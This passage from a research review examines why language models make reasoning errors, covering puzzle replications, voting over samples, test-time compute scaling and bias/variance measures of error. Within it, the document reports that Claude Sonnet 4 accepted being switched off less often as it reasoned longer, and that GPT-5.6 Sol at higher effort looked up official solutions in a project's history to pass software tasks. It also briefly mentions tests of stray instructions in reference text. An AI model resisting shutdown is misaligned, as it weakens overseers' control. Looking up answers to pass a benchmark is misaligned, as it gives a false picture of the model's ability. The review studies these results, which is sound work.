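But a constant rate of slips does not fully explain the Tower of Hanoi results. If the rate were constant, the first error would come at about the same move, on average, in any large puzzle. In Shojaee and colleagues' experiments, first errors came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten, and some runs with twelve disks failed before move 50. Something about the puzzle's size changed how the models played from the start.

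The short puzzles are a more serious problem for the defence. River Crossing with three pairs can be solved in eleven moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong around the fourth. Models also collapsed on Checker Jumping with four checkers on each side, which takes 24 moves. Random slips alone could explain such early failures only if models slipped far more often than they do on the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, the models had a poor method for solving them, or none.

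The finding about supplied algorithms is weaker evidence than it first appears, because neither algorithm would have helped a model much if it was short of working memory. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm is recursive: to move ten disks, move nine out of the way, move the tenth, and move the nine back on top. Moving the nine means first moving eight, and so on, so whoever follows it has to keep track of up to ten unfinished instructions at once. The Checker Jumping algorithm is a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. It doesn't give the correct next move, so carrying it out by hand takes more work than the solution itself.

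### What the replications found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, making ten attempts at each size. To avoid requiring a long answer, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves per call, with each call starting where the last one ended. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is good evidence that output length isn't the whole explanation, though a model that starts from a half-finished position with no stated procedure has to work out the plan again on every call.

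They also had two copies of the model take turns. This went worse, with trouble starting at four disks. The copies rarely broke the rules, but moved disks back and forth without getting anywhere. The copies also kept using large numbers of tokens on the sizes they could not solve. This shows that models can fail without the drop in effort that Shojaee and colleagues saw, and that more effort was not enough to succeed.

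The results on River Crossing were very different. On solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with a boat for two and with a boat for four, even with 100 pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzles were manageable because one pair can act as the crew in a boat for four, taking another pair across on each trip and coming back alone. This takes 197 crossings, but they all follow the same pattern, and the solver only needs to remember which pair is next. With five pairs and a boat for three, there are few valid solutions and no such pattern, so the solver has to search.

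The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. The same model could write nearly 200 correct crossings but fail on an eight-disk tower, which takes 255 moves and requires keeping track of every disk. The impossible puzzles no longer count against the models, and a limit on output length explains only a small part of the failures. The original study still shows that some reasoning models of early 2025 lost track of long procedures they could describe correctly, and failed at some short puzzles that needed planning. The results do not support its broader suggestion of a fundamental barrier, because a different model easily solved many of the River Crossing puzzles.

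### A million moves without an error

A few months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* and minimized the work the model had to do in each call. They chose the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, for one move per call.

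Each call gave the model the rules, the previous move, the current position and a procedure for choosing the next move. The procedure was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. Unlike the recursive algorithm, this procedure does not require remembering unfinished instructions. The model replied with a move and the new position, and a program passed both to the next call.

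One error in a million moves would have spoiled the result, so the program took a vote on every move. It kept sampling replies until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and its wrong replies all agree, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p, the chance that one sample gives the correct move, is 0.999, a run that takes a single sample per move has practically no chance of lasting a million moves. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes raises the chance of a perfect run to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three. They also discarded any reply that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because their tests had shown that such replies often came from confused reasoning. The system made all 1,048,575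 moves correctly.

Most of the model's errors were lapses. When Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on the same 10,000 random moves, it got none of them wrong both times. But a few positions caused repeated errors, and move 10,241 took 18 votes. In the sample replies that got this move wrong, the model read the list of disks on the third peg from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. The correct reading still won the vote, but if the misreading had been more common, voting would have selected it.

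Three votes per move come to more than three million calls. The shortest reply in the first round of voting was 256 tokens long, so the model must have written roughly 800 million tokens or more, compared with about ten million for a plain list of the moves at Lawsen's rate. In theory, the computation required grows only slightly faster than the number of moves, because the lead that each vote requires increases with the logarithm of that number. It depends much more on how finely people divide the task. If a model gets 1% of moves wrong, the formulas imply that asking for 100 moves per call roughly doubles the expected computation for a million-move solution, and asking for 1,000 makes it more than ten thousand times as large. Long answers almost never match each other exactly, so the votes take far longer to settle.

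When each call in the experiment contained only the current position, the model's error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased, so larger towers are not harder to play one move at a time. The earlier long runs probably failed because the model had trouble keeping track of the position through hundreds of moves, or finding the plan again after each interruption. Meyerson and colleagues used different models and supplied a different procedure, so we can't tell from their results which of these was the cause.

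### Does the model get the credit, or the system?

People supplied the procedure for the twenty-disk puzzle, decided how to divide it, and wrote the program that stored the position, rejected bad replies and counted votes. The model applied a two-part rule to a position, which it did correctly about 999 times in 1,000. Only that step shows the model's own competence, because the million-move solution is an achievement of the whole system.

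Success with an outside decomposition shows that the model's rule for a single step is sound, but not that the model could have planned the solution, since the plan was supplied. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated these two abilities, which they call execution and insight. However, they report that models given no strategy most often suggest the same one that the prompts contained, so the model may have been able to plan the solution too.

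A smaller experiment left more of the work to the model. Copies of GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, voted on the proposals, then solved the parts and combined them, voting again on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. People still designed the routine of splitting, solving and voting, but nothing in it was specific to multiplication. We can learn more about what the model knows from this success than from the Tower of Hanoi result, because the decomposition supplied less of the answer.

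### When the parts are right and the whole is wrong

Decomposition can also test a question that is too short for slips to build up. A model may know that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw stands on the Vistula, and still fail when asked which river flows through Marie Curie's birthplace. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Press and colleagues took two-part questions whose parts a model could answer separately and measured the share it got wrong when the parts were combined, which they called the compositionality gap. For OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the gap stayed at around 40% as the models got larger, because larger models learned more single facts without improving as much at combining them.

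The gap narrowed when prompts led the models to write out the intermediate question and its answer. The errors that this removed were resource-limited, even though the task has only two steps, because the models had the facts and needed an extra written step.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the same question for skills in *OMEGA*. They built 40 generators of math problems with adjustable difficulty and used them to train Qwen models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Some test problems were harder versions of the training problems, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practice on an eight-sided one. Training helped a good deal on these, though less as the problems got harder.

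Other test problems combined two skills that the model had practised separately. For example, a model trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial had to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The first factors into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and the second into (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. Training on the separate skills brought only limited improvement on problems like this. Since these models could write out their reasoning, a missing written step is a less likely explanation than it was for GPT-3. But even a model that combines its skills perfectly will do worse on combined problems than on either skill alone. If it gets each skill right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will solve about 64% of the combined problems, so only a score clearly below 64% suggests that it has trouble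 combining them.

Sun and colleagues also tested leading models of the time without further training. As the problems became more complex, accuracy fell almost to zero, even though the models had plenty of computation for reasoning. The written working suggests several causes. Some models found the right answer early and then reasoned their way to a wrong one, and some failures on the hardest problems came from avoiding tedious calculation rather than getting it wrong. This avoidance resembles the drop in effort on Apple's puzzles. In such cases the effective limit is the computation the model uses, which can be far less than the experimenter allows.

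Training had little or no effect on a third group of problems, which call for a change of method. One of them asks for the number of different n-letter words that use at most n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. In training, the model learned to work through cases according to how often a particular letter appears. It is quicker to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that need n copies of one letter, which leaves 240 for five-letter words. The slower method gives the same answer if the model has enough steps, but the number of cases grows with n, so a model that keeps to it will run out of steps on problems that a better method would solve in two lines.

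## Do errors shrink when a model thinks for longer?

A model that fails because it runs out of steps should do better when it can take more. An experimenter can test this by plotting Norman and Bobrow's curve for a language model, keeping the weights and questions the same and varying only the number of reasoning tokens.

### Controlling how long a model thinks

Raising a model's effort setting does not always make it reason for longer. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test for models that operate computers, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 449 reasoning tokens per call at medium effort and 446 at high, so comparing its scores at those two settings would not test the effect of longer reasoning. Models also differ in how much they write at their top setting. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), each model's longest average ranged from about 1,100 tokens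 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7,600 for GPT-5.2. Plotting accuracy against the tokens a model wrote is therefore safer than plotting it against the setting.

The experimenter can also let the model decide how long to reason, then compare its short attempts with its long ones. This comparison can mislead because hard questions lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, removed this problem by drawing 16 attempts at each question and comparing them only with each other. For most of their ten models, the shorter attempts were still more accurate. Even so, a model may write more on one attempt because it has already made a mistake.

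### A puzzle that needs written working

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave models 3,000 abstract puzzles in which the solver must find the two candidates, out of three to sixteen, that determine an outcome. For example, a lamp might depend on two of sixteen switches. The solver knows the rule, such as that the lamp lights only when both switches are on, and sees which switches were on in each of several trials and whether the lamp lit. It then has to find the right pair among 120.

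When DeepSeek's V3 had to answer immediately, its accuracy collapsed almost as soon as the number of candidates grew. It did far better when it could write out its working, and the weights were the same in both cases, so many of its immediate errors were resource-limited. Even with written working, V3 had trouble with the rule that the lamp lit only if exactly one of the two switches was on. R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length, stayed nearly perfect under every rule, but that training changed its weights, so its advantage over V3 may not come from extra tokens alone.

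The models also changed their method as the number of candidates grew. With three candidates, they mostly checked the pairs one by one. With more, they tended to go through the trials and cross off the pairs that each trial ruled out. They did this less often under the "exactly one" rule, where crossing off is slower. For example, if eight of the sixteen switches are on and the lamp lights, 28 of the 120 pairs remain when the rule requires both switches to be on, compared with 64 when it requires exactly one.

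Hu and colleagues conclude that the models balanced the benefit of each method against the computation it required, and that resource rationality can emerge without any training reward for saving computation. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that the models' method changes with the problem. Lieder and Griffiths work out the best procedure first and then look at behaviour, but Hu and colleagues mostly worked backwards from the models' choices, an approach that could explain almost any pattern. Where a model crossed off pairs, they took this to be worth the effort, and where it didn't, they suggested that keeping track of so many pairs took too much effort.

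The pattern was also weak. The number of pairs and trials predicted the choice of method with a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 0 means no better than ignoring them. Another language model classified the methods, and it matched human labels in 86 of 100 cases. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that longer reasoning might reflect difficulty in keeping track of intermediate results rather than a deliberate use of resources. A better test would have the models use each method on the same puzzles and check whether the one they normally choose takes less computation or is more accurate.

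### When longer reasoning makes easy questions harder

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In the controlled setup, they requested different amounts of reasoning. In the natural setup, they let the model decide how long to reason, drew five attempts at each question, and compared them from shortest to longest.

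Their simplest task was a counting question whose answer was always two. A prompt might start with the statement that you have an apple and an orange, continue with up to five irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of computer code, and end with the question of how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but as it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. With five probability statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest.

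Claude's decline is better evidence than R1's that reasoning caused the errors, because it appeared in both setups. R1's steep fall appeared only in the natural setup, where a mistake could have made the attempt long. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on the probability statements and improved on the code when asked to reason more.

In their written reasoning, models kept returning to the irrelevant details, even after considering the simple answer, and tried to use everything in the prompt. That is reasonable for an exam question, where most of the numbers matter. Another version of the task copied the wording of famous puzzles. For example, one prompt gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the question was how many rooms there were. Models treated this as the birthday problem and tried to solve it. Fascendini and colleagues' experiment with altered riddles left open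 whether more reasoning would correct this kind of mistake. On these questions, requesting more reasoning made Claude Opus 4 and R1 less accurate. Irrelevant statements helped o3, probably because they hid the resemblance to the famous puzzle.

Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study correlated with the real grades at 0.73. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions followed study hours fairly closely, but with longer reasoning they depended more on sleep and stress and became less accurate. The effect varied between models, and Qwen3-32B became more accurate with longer reasoning. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model made smaller errors, and longer reasoning stopped reducing accuracy for nearly all of them.

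The models used the examples by finding the students most like the one in question and basing the prediction on those students' grades. This method doesn't require judging how much sleep matters, so a mistaken belief about sleep could remain. The repair therefore doesn't show that the models had only lacked data.

The third task was 200 logic puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. In the natural setup, longer attempts were less accurate for all the models. In the controlled setup the results were mixed, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered as it reasoned more. In the longest attempts, the models often second-guessed themselves and tried one possibility after another, as one would expect if they were already struggling. The puzzles are therefore weak evidence that length itself reduces accuracy.

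More reasoning did not hurt performance on ordinary arithmetic tests, and it did little harm on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Adding parameters and adding reasoning tokens seem to cause different failures, so each needs its own test.

### Reasoning past the right answer

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made models reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop reasoning. On school mathematics problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% at 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at almost 16,000. Its answers also became much more varied.

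Ghosal and colleagues think that this growing variety explains both the rise and the fall. In their simplified model, the expected score is proportional to

(1/√s) × exp(−d²/2s)

where d is the distance between the centre of the model's answers and the best answer, and s is the variance of the answers plus the variance of the curve that scores them. The score is highest when s equals d². If the answers cluster in the wrong place, spreading them out makes more of them land near the target, until they are spread too thinly. On this view the early gain is luck, not better reasoning. That goes further than the evidence. Spreading answers out helps only where the typical answer is wrong, and this model was already right on most questions. A second look may simply have caught some mistakes.

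Splitting the 16,000 tokens among separate attempts and taking a vote raised accuracy by about ten points over normal reasoning. More computation could therefore help the model, but not when it was all used to extend one line of thought. The experiment used only small models, of up to eight billion parameters, and the word "Wait" may itself have suggested that something was wrong.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) instead cut the reasoning off after each line and made the model answer from what it had so far. Models that work with images often reached the right answer early and then changed to a wrong one. Stopping each attempt at its first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten points on average.

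Nobody could use that method in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. It also counts lucky guesses, since a model that keeps changing its answer may reach the right one by chance. However, chance should matter most on multiple-choice questions, and models lost right answers more than twice as often on open questions. Simply making models stop earlier didn't solve the problem. Faulty logic and misread images caused most of the losses, and arithmetic slips caused few.

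Long reasoning can hurt accuracy because failed approaches apparently keep influencing a model after it has abandoned them. When Feng and colleagues removed abandoned approaches from reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer, accuracy rose substantially.

### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

Thinking for longer doesn't give a model facts it lacks, such as a stranger's birthday. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without access to outside sources. For most of them, longer reasoning led to little or no consistent gain in accuracy. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini hardly changed when it wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens.

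Several models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer, mainly because they declined fewer questions. On one test, 95% of GPT-OSS-20B's new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at lower effort. In one case it went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure" while inventing details and without any new evidence.

For facts that cannot be inferred from anything else, Zhao and colleagues derive a limit:

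P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log m

Here m is the number of equally likely answers, and I is the information about the right one that training left in the model. For a birthday the model never learned, m is 365 and I is zero, so the model will be wrong at least 88% of the time. Blind guessing is wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose. The bound does not depend on the number of reasoning tokens.

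In a further experiment on questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% with more reasoning when it could search for documents. Without search, its accuracy did not change even when it used nearly twenty times as many tokens, which places it in what Norman and Bobrow call the data-limited region. Not knowing the fact is not a reasoning error, though becoming confident without evidence may be one.

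### Does less reasoning make answers less consistent?

Consistency can be plotted as well as accuracy. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, measured how often two Qwen3 models changed their answers when the same question was presented differently. For example, the prompt might turn an open question into a multiple-choice one, or add that the user is fairly sure the answer is C.

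Models' answers also vary when the prompt stays the same, so the score is corrected for this. If answers differ 20% of the time between identical prompts and 40% after a hint, the corrected score is (0.4 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.25. Inconsistency rose when the models had to skip or shorten their reasoning. Skipping it nearly doubled the score for changes caused by hints and similar cues. Some of this incoherence is therefore resource-limited.

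Other inconsistencies remained at normal reasoning length. Qwen3-8B scored 0.41 on a test that compares the opinions a model states with the actions it says it would take. More reasoning can also change a stated preference. In Gema and colleagues' tests, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as it reasoned more. This question has no agreed right answer, so the change can't be counted as a gain or loss in accuracy.

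### Results from models of 2026

In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) asked models to measure a material's thermal properties by designing heating experiments and fitting a simulator to the results. In the hardest tasks, the simulator left out some real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample, so a good fit could still give wrong values. For each property, the model reported a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value. The table shows how often the ranges contained the true value in the hardest tasks.

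| Model | Median tokens written per task | Ranges containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3,500 → 5,100 → 47,200 | 62% → 76% → 97% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7,400 → 95,800 | 49% → 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3,300 → 19,200 | 94% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,200 → 12,200 | 39% → 45% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15,900 → 20,000 | 20% → 17% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 800 → 8,200 | 22% → 21% |

With more reasoning, Opus 5.5 identified the physics missing from a simulator in 92% of attempts, up from 35% at its default setting. Most of its errors at the default setting were therefore resource-limited, although they looked like a failure to understand that a simulator can fit well and still be wrong. Gemma wrote ten times as much without improving. The results for Sonnet 4.5 and Muse Glimmer are less informative because neither wrote much more at the higher setting.

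*Mine Odyssey* (2026) also found that performance improved with effort. Claude Opus 5 completed 35.0% of its spatial tasks at low effort and 50.6% at maximum effort, where it wrote 3.4 times as much. But newer models do not always benefit, as Gemini's results on *CaveBench* showed. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests whether models ignore stray instructions in a reference text, which is closer to Gema and colleagues' counting task. Reasoning made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this and helped only larger ones.

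A model's average score can rise with more effort even if it fails some tasks it previously solved. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved five computer-terminal tasks at extra high effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. They ran each task only once per setting, and in a separate test with repeated runs, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance, so an isolated loss is poor evidence that longer reasoning did harm.

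### Interpreting the curve

When accuracy rises with more reasoning and the same weights, at least some of the earlier errors were resource-limited, provided that the model used the extra tokens to reason. Sun and colleagues' tests of effort settings show that a model can also use them to look up the answer. On software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the official solution in the project's history in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When they removed that history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Rising accuracy also doesn't prove that the model's first method was sound, because the model may have used the extra time to replace a faulty rule, as in the coloured-grid puzzles.

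A flat curve is good evidence that a model is using a faulty rule only when the model has the necessary facts and has used many more tokens without improving. A short flat stretch is not enough, since most of Opus 5.5's gain in the thermal tasks came after 5,100 tokens. The curve can also be flat because the model did not really reason for longer, or because the questions are too easy or too hard. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), reasoning length made a clear difference only on questions that models solved some of the time.

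When accuracy falls as a model thinks for longer, a shortage of steps can't explain the additional errors, because the same model avoided them with fewer steps, but an outside limit might. In Weston and colleagues' study, Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 97% to 93% at its highest setting, partly because some attempts reached a limit on total text before submitting an answer. Doubling the limit for those attempts raised the rate to 99%.

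If no such limit is responsible, longer reasoning may be leading the model into a particular mistake, such as treating every detail as relevant. That would suggest a faulty rule that has little effect on short answers. Or the model may be making unrelated slips that accumulate as it writes. Accuracy falls in both cases, so the experimenter has to ask each question many times and check whether the wrong answers are the same.

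## Do errors cancel out when the model answers many times?

Because voting can remove errors that scatter but not errors that agree, asking a question many times helps to tell the two apart.

Suppose two models each give the right answer on 40% of samples. The first spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers, each appearing 10% of the time. The second gives the same wrong answer on the remaining 60% of samples. A vote over many samples would pick the right answer for the first model and the wrong answer for the second.

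*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a limit on how often such a vote can go astray. If a model can give m different answers, and the most common one leads the next by a margin γ, a vote over K independent samples returns the most common answer with a probability of at least

1 − (m − 1) × exp(−Kγ²/2)

The first model has seven possible answers and a margin of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A vote over 100 samples is therefore right at least 93% of the time, and a vote over 200 samples is right more than 99.9% of the time. The second model becomes less accurate with more samples. It is right 40% of the time with one sample, about 25% with a vote over 11, and about 2% with a vote over 101.

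### Voting on real questions

Real models make both kinds of error. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 attempts by a very small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. Single attempts were right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45%, and almost all the gain came in the first 64 samples. But for only 20% of the problems was the model right on more than half its attempts. So more than half of the vote's successes were on problems the model usually got wrong, where its errors were scattered enough for the right answer to win.

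On 88% of the problems, at least one of the 256 attempts was right. The gap between 88% and 45% consists of problems where the model sometimes gave the right answer but gave some wrong answer more often. A program that checks answers could pick out the right one on these problems, even though a vote would choose a wrong one.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found a less favourable pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting did harm on questions that the models already tended to get wrong. For example, if voting lowers the chance of a right answer from 20% to zero on two questions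 and raises it from 50% to 100% on a third, it harms most of the questions but still raises the average.

Strong agreement was a poor sign of accuracy for these two models. On the questions where each model's samples agreed most, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time, and Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, which is little better than guessing. Both models are small and old, and GPQA is very hard for them.

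### Splitting error into bias and variance

A vote gives only a verdict of right or wrong on each question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is steady and how much varies between attempts. They used a standard formula from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the separate answers scatter around that average. They then defined

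Error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

with both totals taken over all the questions. A value of 0 means that the model's answer to each question never varies, so any error is the same every time. A value of 1 means that the errors have no steady direction.

Hägele and colleagues calculated this in more than one way, and the simplest uses the Brier score. It represents an answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for every other option. The error is the squared distance between that list and the list for the right answer. A right answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores 2 because its list differs from the right one by 1 in two places.

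Both models in the example are wrong 60% of the time, so each has an average error of 1.2. The first model's average answer is 0.4 for the right option and 0.1 for each of the six wrong ones. Its squared bias is 0.6² + 6 × 0.1² = 0.42, and the remaining 0.78 is variance. The table adds the second model and a third that always gives the same wrong answer.

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Vote over many samples |
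|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 40% of the time, six wrong answers | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 65% | Right |
| Right 40% of the time, one wrong answer | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% | Wrong |
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% | Wrong |

Averaging E samples divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. With ten samples, the first model's error falls from 1.2 to about 0.5, and it can never fall below 0.42, because the average still includes the wrong answers. A vote discards them and reduces the error to zero. For the second model, averaging reduces the error towards 0.72, while a vote raises it to 2. A model with a sizeable bias can therefore still get the right answer by voting, provided the right answer is its most common one.

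Hägele and colleagues tested averaging on OpenAI's o4-mini, with 320 samples per GPQA question and groups of up to 32. The variance fell as 1/E, where E is the group size, and the bias stayed the same. This has to happen whenever the samples are independent, so the result confirms that the measurements work, but we learn little about o4-mini from it.

### High error-incoherence with few errors

A model that is rarely wrong can still have high error-incoherence. Suppose it answers a question correctly with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. With the Brier score, its error is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 98%, its error-incoherence also rises from 60% to 98%, even though its error falls from 0.8 to 0.04.

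Another model might also be right 98% of the time because it always gets 98 questions out of 100 right and always gets the other two wrong. Its error-incoherence is zero. The measure separates these two models well, but it can't show which of two models makes fewer errors.

Critics saw this as a reason to reject the name. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model with a tiny variance and an even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same output would count as coherent. In the comments, one of the researchers behind the study agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The measure still describes the errors that remain, as it was designed to do.

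### Reasoning length and model size

Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on tasks that included GPQA and software repairs. They usually drew 30 samples per question. On the exam questions they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance there reflects sensitivity to the prompt.

In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To keep difficulty the same, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

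This still doesn't show that length causes the scatter, because a model may write more when an attempt is already going wrong. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one, an effect that would come from the questions rather than the models.

Asking for more reasoning is a better test, and it gave the opposite result. Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so variance must have fallen by a larger proportion than bias. We would expect this if models used some of the extra reasoning to catch slips. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and naturally long attempts.

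How error-incoherence changes with model size depends on how hard the questions are. Hägele and colleagues gave Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend there was noisy. On the hardest questions, bias and variation between attempts both shrank as the models grew, but bias shrank faster, so variation made up a greater share of the remaining error.

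According to the LessWrong post, the study's abstract overemphasized the cases where error-incoherence rose with model size. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of MMLU questions. In a revised summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues say that error-incoherence does not change consistently with model intelligence, which fits the data better.

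### Errors that every sample repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* examines the extreme case, self-consistent errors, where all fifteen samples repeat the same wrong answer. This test is strict, because a model that gives a particular wrong answer on 90% of samples will give it fifteen times in a row only about 21% of the time. The number of errors that meet it also depends on the temperature, which was 0.5 in this study. A higher temperature would have reduced the agreement somewhat.

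The study counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

This may be consistent with the finding that bias shrank faster than variance on the hardest MMLU questions, because the two studies used different questions and measured different things. For example, a wrong answer that a model gives on 80% of samples adds a lot of bias but doesn't count as self-consistent. The total can also stay steady while many individual errors change, because a larger model may correct some of a smaller model's consistent errors and settle on a single wrong answer to other questions where the smaller model's answers varied.

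Different models mostly make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. This may be partly because the Llama model is five times as large and gets more of the questions right. Still, there would probably be more overlap if most of these errors came from misconceptions common in the text all models learn from. Because the overlap is low, a second model can often expose an error that further samples from the first would only repeat. The study also found that the second model's internal activity helps detect such errors.

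### Why wrong answers agree more after reasoning

Althoubi's experiment with reasoning switched on and off, which found that reasoning made the remaining wrong answers coincide more, shows how the mix of errors changes when the weights stay the same. The whole study contains 74,944 samples: eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from eight models, counting each of the two Qwen3 models twice, once with reasoning and once without. To measure agreement among the wrong answers to a problem, Althoubi used a collision index:

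C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong samples, nₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer a, and the sum runs over all distinct wrong answers. The index is the chance that two wrong samples picked at random give the same answer. If four of six wrong samples give the same answer, and the other two differ from those and from each other, the index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4.

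For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised the index from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA and from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Across the two Qwen3 models and five tests, the median increase was about 0.13. Four of the ten increases were too uncertain to count as evidence on their own, so the conclusion depends on all ten being increases.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors came from fewer, harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which a model made at least two errors with reasoning and at least two without. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such problems, and the index rose in all nine.

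Althoubi describes this as reasoning concentrating errors, but the same result could appear if reasoning only removed some of them. Suppose that without reasoning a model gets six of eight samples wrong, three because of the same trap and three because of unrelated slips. The index is (3 × 2)/(6 × 5), or 0.2. If reasoning corrects only the slips, the three remaining wrong samples all agree and the index rises to 1, even though the model is no more likely to fall into the trap than before. On this reading, reasoning mostly removes resource-limited errors and leaves those with other causes. The index can't distinguish this from the model becoming more likely to give one particular wrong answer, but counting how often each wrong answer occurs among all eight samples could.

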